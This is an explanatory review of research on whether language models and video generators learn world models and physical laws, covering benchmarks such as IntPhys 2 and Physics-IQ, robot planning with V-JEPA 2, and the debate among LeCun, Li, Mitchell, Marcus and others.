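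The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Two models can both be right on 98% of steps but differ greatly in how many of their forecasts have no errors. If a model gets every step wrong in 2% of tasks and is perfect in the others, 98% of its forecasts have no errors. If it misses the same step in every 50-step task, all of its forecasts contain an error. Real tasks can resemble this second case. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 31 simulated environments and found that performance depended mainly on a few key steps, while the total number of steps was a weak guide to difficulty.

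After a mistake, the model predicts from a wrong state, so its later steps are likely to be less accurate than the 98% measured from true states. This doesn't change the share of forecasts with no mistakes (36%), but it makes the other 64% less accurate. Many mistakes are harmless, however. For example, an agent can still find a glass if the model gets the colour of the shelf wrong.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured prediction over both single steps and whole tasks in text-based environments, including household chores, science experiments and an online shop. They fine-tuned small language models on records of what GPT-4o did there and what happened next. Zhu recommends this kind of training because general text gives a model only indirect knowledge of what actions do.

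| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples, next state exactly right | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, next state exactly right | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, consistency over whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| Online shop | 57% | 79% | 67% |

An answer counts as exactly right only if it matches the environment's text, so the fine-tuned model's advantage may partly come from knowing how each environment words things. To measure consistency, the researchers let agents carry out tasks inside the fine-tuned model and then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the success rate of agents acting directly in the real environment.

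If errors were independent, 98.6% accuracy per step would leave only about half of 50-step science tasks free of errors. Consistency was 91%, so the tasks were probably shorter or many of the errors did no harm. In the shop, the model couldn't predict which products a search would return. Giving it the real search results at the start raised GPT-4o's consistency from 56% to nearly 100%.

The choice of training records mattered here, as it did for the taxi networks, which handled detours better after training on random walks. In the science environment, a model trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour had a consistency of 0.49 when the weaker GPT-4o-mini used it. Training on the same number of records from four different agents raised this to 0.81.

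### When the model writes the simulation

A language model can write and run a program that simulates the world instead of predicting each step itself. Li and colleagues had five models do this for Freeciv. Each program ran 50 times with different random numbers, and the model could correct it by checking its output against past events. On 30 decision points, writing a simulation raised Sol's capture from −0.53 to −0.24. The other four models did worse with code. Kimi K3, for example, fell from −0.36 to −0.54. Sol's ordinary forecasts also got worse, from 0.34 to 0.26.

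A program does arithmetic and carries numbers forward correctly. But if one of its rules is wrong, it applies that rule at every step, and it omits anything its author forgot. Its errors are therefore far from independent, and a good simulation depends on the author knowing the rules.

The world model may be in the program, in the network that wrote it, or partly in each. The program predicts the next state from the current one, so it can be a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense if its errors are small enough, and anyone can read and run it. But the network chose which facts to include, turned the reports into a starting state and wrote the rules. If someone deleted the program and the network could write an equally good one from memory, the essential knowledge would be in the network. If the network found the rules only by testing drafts against past events, much of the knowledge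 would be in the program and the records of those events. *Agentic World Modeling* ranks systems that revise their own model after failed predictions above those that only simulate many steps. Correcting a program against past events is a limited form of such revision.

For someone relying on the answer, how well the language model and its tools work together matters more than how well either works alone. A reliability test should therefore give the language model the tools it will have in use. Probing the network alone could miss a good world model that exists only in code.

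### Does better prediction lead to better decisions?

Predictions are most useful before an action that can't be undone. In the online shop, a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents use the fine-tuned model to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. Allowing 50 checks left GPT-5 at 51.5%, so more checking didn't always help. In the July 2026 version, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report a 15% gain on the science tasks for agents that learned to predict the effects of actions before learning to act.

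The gains in Freeciv were less certain. A Qwen model played 150 turns in each of 76 worlds, with or without forecasts and advice from a language model. Its average final score was 157.5 without help, 164.0 with help from another copy of itself and 160.8 with help from Kimi K3. The 95% interval for the larger gain runs from −4 to 17 points, so the help may have made no difference.

In a shorter, 20-turn test, Li and colleagues compared plans revised on a model's advice with plans the agent revised alone. Advice from Sol and Opus 5 added 1.4 and 1.3 points on average, but again both intervals include zero. Some of the advice was clearly good. In one game, the agent had decided to abandon two cities because a calculator gave a 100% chance of losing them. Opus 5 pointed out that this figure assumed an attack, which might not come. With the revised plan, the agent kept an average of 3.75 of its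 nine cities instead of 1.75.

The models were less useful for choosing between finished plans. Picking the plan with the best predicted result brought no clear gain for any of the four advisers, while picking the one that did best in trial runs of the game gained 2.4 points over a random choice.

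## Do models trained on images and video learn physical laws?

Video shows motion that writers rarely describe, so a model might learn physical laws by training on enough of it. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposing views on whether this happens. Proponents argue that a model can't predict the next frame without knowing how things move, including that they fall. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can't intervene and see the effect, and that it can produce realistic video just by repeating common patterns.

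Researchers have tested both multimodal models, which answer questions about a clip in words, and video generators, which take an image, usually with a text prompt, and produce the frames that follow. Most current generators make these frames by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A number called the seed determines the noise, so changing the seed changes the video.

V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model from Meta, turns the visible parts of a video into vectors and predicts the vectors of the missing parts. In Zhu's terms, it is a latent-space model, as opposed to one that predicts observations. It can ignore unpredictable details, such as leaves moving behind the table, but nobody can watch its predictions, because it doesn't produce words or pictures.

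### Testing for surprise

Infants can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists show them events and time how long they look. If a toy rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, infants tend to look longer, which suggests that they expected the toy to be there. To apply this violation-of-expectation method to a model, researchers make pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and check whether the model can tell which is which, a task on which guessing is right 50% of the time.

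For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 such clips with a game engine. The clips test whether a model expects objects to continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is possible only without the obstacle, so a model can't do well just by learning that one kind of motion looks odd.

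The researchers asked multimodal models whether each clip was plausible. For V-JEPA 2 and other predictive models, they measured prediction error instead. These models predict each short stretch of video from the frames before it, and the error is the distance between the prediction and what follows. The error should be larger for the impossible clip. The table also gives scores on the original IntPhys, an older test with much simpler scenes.

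| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 96% | 92% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| V-JEPA, the earlier version | 98% | 54% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 54% | 53% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85% | 49% | 49% |

The main-set scores overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and report the best run. They ran the models on the held-out set only once. That set has only 172 pairs, so random guessing would match V-JEPA 2's 56% about one time in twenty.

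V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% is harder to interpret. The new scenes are photorealistic, the camera often moves, and objects stay hidden for longer. Some of the predictive models can process only 16 frames at a time, so a model might fail because the frames showing the ball are no longer in its input, rather than because it hasn't learned that hidden objects still exist. The scores are also from 2025, and developers have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash several times since then, so the table doesn't show how well current multimodal models would do.

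### Predicting a filmed experiment

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests video generators on real footage. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a falling chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and ran each one twice in front of three cameras. A generator receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that clip, and must produce the next five seconds. A program then compares the generated video with the real one, checking where, when and how much things moved and how far the pixels differ.

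A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the real one as well as the second filming does. The scale is set this way because two runs of the same experiment never look identical. There is no human score because the task is to produce video. Of the eight generators in the 2025 study, VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark itself. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a rotating platform, but the video showed a paintbrush rotating on a stationary platform. After correcting these faults and changing the scoring, Rädsch and colleagues tested six newer generators, which scored between 25 and 35. Grok Imagine Video scored highest, at 34.8.

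The new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones, but the researchers also ran the six generators on the original version. The best scored 35.4, compared with 22.8 for the best 2025 generator that saw only one frame. By June 2026, the record on the original version was 62.6, set by a method that uses a latent world model to improve a generator's physics while it makes the video. Generators have made real progress on this test but remain well below the level of a repeated experiment.

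### Inside and outside the training range

Outsiders don't know exactly what footage a commercial video generator was trained on, so a correct prediction might come from a learned law or from memorised scenes that were similar. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own generators on simulated videos of plain coloured shapes. They used three scenarios: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a thrown ball falling under gravity. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the networks from 22 million to 310 million parameters. Each network was given three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest.

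For the ball at constant speed, a network only has to continue the ball's motion. When the ball's size and speed were within the training range, the largest network's average error in speed was 0.012, which was almost perfect because the measuring program itself had an error of 0.010 on correct videos. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized network's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

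Kang and colleagues then trained a network on videos of only slow and fast balls and showed it balls of medium speed. The generated balls sped up or slowed down until their speeds resembled those in the training videos. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the training speeds, the network mostly got the speeds in between right. The networks also handled new collisions well if the speeds lay between ones they had seen.

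Another experiment gave clearer signs of copying. A network trained on fast balls moving left to right made slow balls move too fast. When the training videos also included mirror images, in which balls moved right to left, some slow balls reversed direction. No law of motion would produce this, but a network that imitates the most similar training video might do so when it picks a mirrored one.

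The researchers also tested which similarities mattered most. They trained a network on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The network turned the ball into a blue square, and it made this kind of change in all 1,400 tests. Across all such comparisons, the networks preserved colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. The test with the blue ball was somewhat unfair, because colour and shape always went together in the training data.

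More encouragingly, the study also found that networks trained on more combinations of objects made fewer physical errors. In a second simulator, each video contained a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing. When a network was trained on six of the others, people judged 67% of its videos physically wrong. That figure fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60.

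Kang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more data aren't enough for video models to learn physical laws. Their evidence supports this for small networks trained on one kind of motion. When a network is trained only on balls within a certain range of speeds, imitating the examples works about as well as learning the true law, much as ellipses worked about as well as gravity for the orbit network. General video generators learn from far more varied footage. If they also imitate, their training will leave fewer gaps where they fail, and those gaps will be harder to find.

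### Requests for different physics

Researchers can look for gaps in released generators by asking for unusual physics. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave three open generators simple drawn scenes, such as a disc about to fall, with prompts that described how strong gravity should be. They tracked the disc and calculated the gravity that would explain its path. This method recovered the true values almost perfectly on simulated videos.

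Khanbayov and Kurban found that the seed determined the gravity in CogVideoX's videos, and that the requested value made no detectable difference. One seed gave about 11.4 m/s² for every request between 5 and 15, and another gave about 7.1. An average over many seeds would have hidden this. They found that two other explanations did not fit. If the generator imitated the nearest familiar case, it should have followed ordinary requests and stuck at the edge of the familiar range when a request went beyond it. If it had one built-in default, its output should have drifted towards that value.

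This counts against only the simplest version of the imitation account, since a generator might imitate a different training case for each seed. The study also has serious limits, because the generators were already old, the drawings looked nothing like ordinary video, and 10 of the 18 combinations of generator and physical quantity produced no video with motion clear enough to measure.

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators, some of them much newer, on realistic household scenes made with a physics simulator. In one scene, a sliding book hits a can, and only the faster of two books tips the can onto a shelf. The prompt states the gravity, the friction and the starting speed. To estimate these values from a generated video, the researchers reran the scene in the simulator with many values and kept those that best reproduced the motion in the video.

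They have to vary one quantity at a time because different causes can produce the same motion. A book sliding on a flat table slows down at a rate of

a = μg

where μ is the friction and g is gravity. Halving the friction and doubling gravity would leave the motion unchanged, so the video can reveal g only if μ is known.

The method's error for gravity was 3.6% on correct simulated videos. Among the generators, MiniMax-H3 had the lowest error, at 73.5%. When a prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², objects in MiniMax-H3's video moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than on Earth. Across the ten generators, measured gravity was barely related to the gravity requested. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos.

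A generator could fail to follow such requests and still be a good model of life on Earth, since few videos have captions that state the gravity. But the default gravity in generated videos also seems to be wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban describe an earlier study which found that objects in these videos accelerate more slowly than they would on Earth.

Training can reduce the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Wan on their simulated videos and tested it on four types of interaction they had left out. Its error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69% for gravity, and from 93% to between 13% and 16% for starting speed. The new interactions involved objects and ranges of gravity, friction and speed already covered in training. The improvement therefore resembles Kang and colleagues' success with new combinations, and doesn't show that the generator can go beyond its training range.

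### Realistic video and failed forecasts

A video can look realistic even when what happens in it is physically wrong. In the 2025 Physics-IQ study, Sora had the lowest physics score, but its videos were the hardest for Gemini 1.5 Pro to tell from real ones. When Gemini saw a Sora video next to a real one, it identified the fake only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Runway Gen 3, another generator, was given a clip of a burning match being lowered into water. It continued the clip with high-quality frames of an impossible sequence, in which a candle appeared and the match lit it.

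Similarity to the correct video is no better a guide. PhysResponse measured it with PSNR, a standard score that rises as the pixels of two videos become more similar. The table compares this score with how far objects moved relative to the correct distance, the error in gravity, and performance on pairs of prompts with opposite correct outcomes, such as the slow and fast books. A generator that ignores the difference between two prompts gets 0% on these pairs.

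| | PSNR | Movement | Gravity error | Both outcomes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame repeated as a still | 37.8 | 0% | not measured | not measured |
| PhysRVG | 30.3 | 1% | 140% | 0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 27.7 | 80% | 74% | 19% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 22.9 | 3% | 115% | 5% |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 21.0 | 63% | 89% | 42% |
| Correct simulated videos | not applicable | 91% | 4% | not applicable |

A still picture scored higher on PSNR than all ten generators. Most of the scene doesn't move, so a generator that moves an object to slightly the wrong place scores lower than one that leaves it where it was. PhysRVG, which had extra training in physics, came closest to the still picture's score because it barely moved anything. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B had one of the lowest PSNR scores but got both outcomes right most often.

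Judgements of plausibility have similar problems. *PhysWeep* asked a multimodal model to rate its videos from 1 to 5, and the model gave 5 to a clip that dissolved into noise and 1 to a clean fall. *Video-Coder* (2026) reports that CogVideoX-1.5 scored 77% for physical plausibility on another benchmark, although its objects hardly moved in PhysResponse. The tasks were different, but a judge can find few faults in a scene where little happens.

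The same paper describes a model trained to write a program that animates a plain draft of the scene, sometimes using a physics simulation. The video generator then follows this draft. Using these drafts raised MiniMax-H3's plausibility score by 24 points to 78%. Much of the physics is then in the program, as with the simulations that language models wrote for Freeciv.

Even when a generator gets the outcome right, it may rely little on a model of the scene. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple might fall only because the prompt said it would. The prompts behind the last column of the table described what should happen. When Li and colleagues used prompts without these descriptions, no generator got both outcomes right in more than 12% of pairs. Many outcomes also depend little on the exact physics. In 929 of 2,385 comparisons,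 the generated event was correct even though the gravity was far off. The event was wrong despite nearly correct gravity in only 48.

A failed forecast is also weak evidence that a model knows nothing about dynamics. Some experiments have more than one possible result, and Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that Physics-IQ can mark a valid alternative as wrong. Kang and colleagues found cases in which a single pixel determines whether a ball fits through a gap, so the opening frame doesn't show whether it will.

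Faults unrelated to physics can also lower a model's Physics-IQ score. For example, a moving camera changes every pixel, even if the objects in the video move correctly. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025 and only 12.7 in April 2026. Rewritten prompts, which asked more explicitly for a fixed camera among other changes, raised the April score to 25.3.

A generator may also encode more than its videos show. Probes in *RigidBench* recovered positions and contacts from Wan's internal activity, but not velocity. Testing whether a generator has a model of a scene therefore requires changing one physical condition, measuring the resulting motion and, where possible, examining the network's internal activity.

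### Solving tasks and moving robots

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) gives the most favourable reading of video generators, where "zero-shot" means without training for the task. It reported that Google's Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, solve simple mazes and imitate tool use when given only an image and an instruction. Three of its nine authors had also worked on the original Physics-IQ study, so the two papers don't come from rival groups. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) also says that Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way consistent with gravity and momentum.

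These results show that training on video produces abilities that nobody specifically trained for. But most of the tasks don't depend on dynamics. A generator can trace a path through a maze without being able to predict how fast a glass falls. The basketball example shows what Veo 3 can do, but showing that it is reliable would require measuring how often the ball's acceleration is right in such videos.

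Robots offer a more direct test, because a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong movement. Zhu describes two ways for an agent to use a learned predictor. It can practise inside the predictor, as when Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents entirely within simulations that a network had generated, or it can compare possible actions before choosing one. V-JEPA 2 supports the second method. It encodes the current camera image as a vector z and a picture of the goal as z_goal. A planner then searches for the sequence of movements a whose predicted result P(z, a) is closest to the goal:

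a* = argmin ‖P(z, a) − z_goal‖

Meta's researchers gave V-JEPA 2 extra training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of an arm's movements. The model then controlled arms in two laboratories as they picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, although none of the recordings came from those laboratories. The robot made the first planned movement, took a new picture and planned again.

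This is stronger evidence than a realistic video. The predictions alone determine which movement the arm makes, so they must contain useful information about what its actions do. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found agents that succeeded even though their world models predicted badly, but those agents also had other trained parts to rely on.

Still, this requires only limited knowledge of physics. The planner needs the predictions only to rank the available movements correctly, and it can correct small errors when it receives the next picture. An arm that moves a cup slowly can therefore succeed with a model that would not help predict where a glass will land after a hard push. The same family of models scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, where objects stay out of sight for longer.

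It isn't yet clear whether better physics in video generators would make robots more capable. Li and colleagues suggest that their training videos could help robots predict the effects of their actions, but haven't tested this.

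## Why do researchers read the same results differently?

Researchers can accept every measurement in the previous sections and still disagree about whether general AI systems have world models. They make different assumptions about what AI systems can learn from text, what a failure proves, what form a world model must take, and how far findings about small networks apply to large ones.

### Can text carry enough information?

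Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language has turned out to be easy for machines but the physical world hard. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, as reported by 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The teenager has also spent some sixteen years looking at the world, which supports LeCun's argument. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he argued in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

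*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) gives LeCun's technical reasons. A language model can't know which word comes next, but it can give every word a probability because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun would therefore train an encoder to drop unpredictable details, together with a predictor that works only on what is left. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and ignores where each molecule is. V-JEPA 2, the model from the previous section that moved robot arms, follows this design.

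Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, also thinks that text is the wrong starting point. In a June 2026 essay for the company, she wrote that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, including how objects respond to force. The roboticist Martin Hebert made a similar point in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He considers picking up a coffee mug much more complex than predicting a word, since it involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and its contact with the mug.

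By contrast, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has speculated that language models develop abstract models of the world from language alone, according to Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). The idea is that people write about a world they have seen, so a model that predicts their words well enough must learn about that world.

Part of this dispute is about two kinds of knowledge. Physics textbooks explain how friction slows a sliding glass, so a model can learn the rule from text. But no text gives the friction of a particular table this morning, so the model needs a camera or a gentle test push to find it. Sutskever's view is more plausible for general rules, and LeCun's for facts about a particular object at a particular time.

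Many chatbots now also take in images, sound and video, but this may not be enough. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford HAI, which Li co-founded, states that most such systems still can't track a coherent environment over time.

The test results don't clearly favour either side. V-JEPA 2 and the multimodal chatbots all scored close to chance on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2's control of robot arms is good evidence that LeCun's design can learn the effects of actions, but it doesn't show that a model trained mainly on language couldn't learn them too.

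In April 2026, LeCun called language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and said that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The claim about agents is too strong for environments that text describes fully, such as simulated household chores, where a small fine-tuned language model predicted the outcomes of actions almost perfectly. It is closer to the truth for the strategy game Freeciv, where every unaided model did worse than predicting that actions would have no effect.

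Several of these people have founded companies based on their answers. LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. In September 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, and the deal was expected to close by the end of the year (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*). OpenAI, which Sutskever co-founded, sells access to language models. These financial interests are a reason to trust test results over confident statements on a stage, though they don't make any of these people wrong.

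### What does a failure show?

LeCun also describes language models that seem brilliant until someone asks an unusual version of a question, and then they appear to lack very basic knowledge. He attributes this to training that can't cover every version of every question. But a model could fail this way either because it never learned the basic idea or because it learned the idea and didn't apply it.

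Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A person who can multiply will still get some sums wrong when tired. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply this distinction to AI and argue that performance is only defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that other facts can overturn it. A model can pass a test without the competence if its training data included similar questions, or if a superficial pattern gives the right answers, as when models estimated mechanical advantage by counting pulleys. It can also fail despite having the competence because something unrelated interferes.

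Millière and Buckner also warn against the "redescription fallacy", such as arguing that a language model can't reason because its initial training only rewards it for predicting tokens, so that must be all it does. This argument leaves out the later training that developers give models for other purposes. It also treats the goal a system was trained on as a full description of what the system does. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but researchers showed by editing its activity that it used a representation of the board.

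Good predictions also don't prove that a network has a world model, even though a world model might be the best way to make them. The orbit network predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly, but researchers found no sign that it had learned Newton's law.

Arguments about what training could teach in principle have a poor record in linguistics. In 1957, Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model might treat a grammatical but meaningless sentence as no closer to English than the same words in an ungrammatical order. Millière and Buckner describe models that made verbs agree with subjects many words away, even though every verb in their training text stood next to its subject. In another experiment, erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activity made its agreement worse, so the model had been using that information. This history gives Sutskever some support, though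 grammar, unlike gravity, is a property of text itself.

To distinguish a missing competence from a slip, researchers can remove a suspected obstacle without helping the model with the answer. When Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the Physics-IQ prompts, partly to ask more clearly for a fixed camera, Sora 2's score doubled, so part of its earlier failure probably had nothing to do with physics. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, cites results in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, and 99% when different software connected it to the test. Unless the new software supplied part of the solution, most of the points lost in the first result were due to slips.

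Other failures are better evidence that a model lacks a competence. For example, Tang and colleagues found a shortcut inside CodeLlama and used it to correctly predict the model's mistakes about removed objects.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how quickly the evidence about reasoning models seemed to reverse. Researchers at Apple called the models' reasoning an "illusion of thinking" because accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Then models of the same general kind won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results alone don't prove that the collapse was a slip or that the medals came from memorized answers.

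A defender of language models could use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away any failure. To avoid this, they should say in advance what keeps a model from using its competence, and predict that performance will recover when that obstacle is removed. Reliability also depends on performance. A person deciding whether to let a robot move a glass needs the robot to predict correctly, not just to be capable of it.

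### One model or many?

Mitchell concluded in 2025 that there was not yet strong evidence that language models develop abstract world models. She had already changed her mind about Othello-GPT once. She was unimpressed by the first successful probes because they were powerful enough to have computed the board state themselves. Later linear probes impressed her, and she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result.

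Mitchell became doubtful again after learning that Othello-GPT seemed to compute the board with many local rules. She compares these rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. The rules may give the right answer almost every time, but they are hard to use for new questions and would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board. Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models because they lack the memory and speed to rely on huge numbers of rules, and that AI systems may need similar limits.

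Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wants world models to be stable and updatable. He has campaigned for nearly a decade for models made of explicit symbols, and in September 2026 he wrote that GPT-6 Astra had vindicated him. Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. It wrote compact notes on each environment as it played, such as which way a hub was facing, how long each mechanism was and what each control did. Marcus called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and said that nobody yet knew the answer.

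Astra's notes make it harder to say whether the system uses a compact model or a collection of heuristics. The notes are a compact model, and Astra can revise them when something changes. But its network may still rely on thousands of local rules to produce them.

Some researchers doubt that a world model needs to be unified. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows for "local" models that cover only some subjects. Mitchell thinks that people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics. LeCun describes science as using many models too, and points out that nobody would use quantum field theory to predict a conversation, because psychology describes it at a more useful level. He would also build AI systems with several levels, where the lower levels make detailed short-term predictions and the higher levels make rougher predictions further ahead.

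World Labs expects the field to end up with a single model that can render, simulate and plan. zhangxinyue (2025) quotes Li as saying that a universal world model will need both explicit 3D scenes, which her company generates, and the implicit representations that LeCun prefers.

Many partial models could be enough if they agree where they overlap and the system picks the right one for each situation. Suppose a robot has one accurate model of how glasses slide and another of how they tip. A push near the rim of a tall glass tips it over before it slides, so the robot would get the wrong answer if it used the sliding model. Scientists also have to choose between partial theories, but they can usually tell roughly where each one applies. Language models may lack this ability, as GPT-4's inconsistent answers to the seating puzzles suggest, although newer models may do better.

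### From Othello to chatbots

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, openly generalizes from small networks to large ones. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, he calls Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and has "little doubt" that models trained on human text do so too. He also notes that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages, which he finds hard to explain unless such models understand the world to some extent. Mitchell generalizes in the same way but suggests that large models may be brittle because they rely on similar heuristics on a much larger scale.

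Someone who treats Othello-GPT's internal board as evidence about chatbots should treat its heuristics as evidence too, unless there is a reason only one of them would carry over. Some of the known differences between small and large systems favour world models in chatbots, and others favour heuristics. A chatbot learns a huge variety of tasks, and Zhang and colleagues' proof suggests that this variety makes it useful to learn the facts those tasks share. But Othello-GPT saw 20 million games on one kind of board, and no chatbot has seen nearly as many records of people pushing glasses. A larger network also has room for more local rules, which on Mitchell's account reduces the pressure to find an abstract model.

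Experiments on small networks are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common. Othello-GPT shows that a network can form and use a representation it wasn't explicitly trained to form, and the taxi and orbit networks show that a network can predict accurately without having a good world model. Researchers have to test chatbots to find out how often either happens in them.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

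The case that capable general models have reliable world models needs four premises:

1. The training data contain enough information to settle many physical and causal questions.
2. If the tasks are varied enough, representing the real structure of the world is the simplest way to do well at all of them.
3. Training finds that representation.
4. The model uses it when answering.

Under idealized conditions, Zhang and colleagues proved something close to the premise about simplicity. It is much less certain that training finds the right representation. Training failed to find it in the orbit network, but that network had only one task, and nobody has shown that training succeeds or fails at this in a general model across ordinary physical questions. The evidence is mixed on whether models use the representations they have. Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changed its moves,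 but OLMo-2-1B's good estimate of a hidden state had no detectable effect on its predictions.

Sceptics need four premises as well:

1. A model with a reliable world model would keep giving right answers when a situation changes but the rules stay the same.
2. Current models often fail after such changes.
3. They fail because they lack the structure, not because something else got in the way.
4. More training of the same kind won't supply it.

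The opening premise follows from the meaning of "reliable", as long as the claim of reliability covers the changed situation. There are many examples of failures after small changes, but most come from small networks or outdated models. The box experiments support the claim that missing structure causes some of these failures, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why that explanation needs checking case by case.

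The prediction that more training won't help has the least support. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B almost never made CodeLlama's mistake about the peach, and Astra did well in environments designed to be unfamiliar. LeCun and Li could reply that neither test involved real physical objects.

### What the mathematical proofs change

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten important open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) singles out two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*. One is the first construction of a non-sofic group, which answered one of the most important open questions in group theory. The other is a proof about how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow, which he hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. Gowers still doubts that language models are better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics,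 because models that work so fast would then have produced many more results.

These proofs are hard to reconcile with a common sceptical view, described by Millière and Buckner, that language models only interpolate, meaning that they handle cases similar to their training examples and fail elsewhere. No model could have memorized a proof that didn't exist yet. A sceptic might answer that the proofs recombine familiar techniques, but then interpolation would also cover much of what human mathematicians do.

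LeCun points out in his conversation with Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own answers during training. This explains why language models do well at mathematics and code better than his claim in Seoul that both involve predictable sequences. Predictability doesn't explain the new results very well, since nobody could have predicted the proof of an open problem.

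Checking also means that a model doesn't have to be right often. Suppose it has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and a program rejects every wrong one. After 500 independent attempts, its chance of having found a proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A robot that predicted only 1% of pushes correctly would be useless, because the final check on a prediction about pushing a glass is to push it, which could break it.

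A mathematical problem also states everything that determines its answer, even if the answer is hard to find. A question about a glass usually leaves out the friction, the glass's weight and whether the table is wet. With causal questions, two explanations can also fit the same observations, as in the example of homes with toddlers, and better mathematics alone can't decide between them.

OpenAI released many more mathematical results in October. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the company had not disclosed its procedure or its failure rate, so outsiders could not tell how far the method would generalize beyond mathematics. He thought the method might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever combination of synthetic training data and Lean, a proof-checking language.

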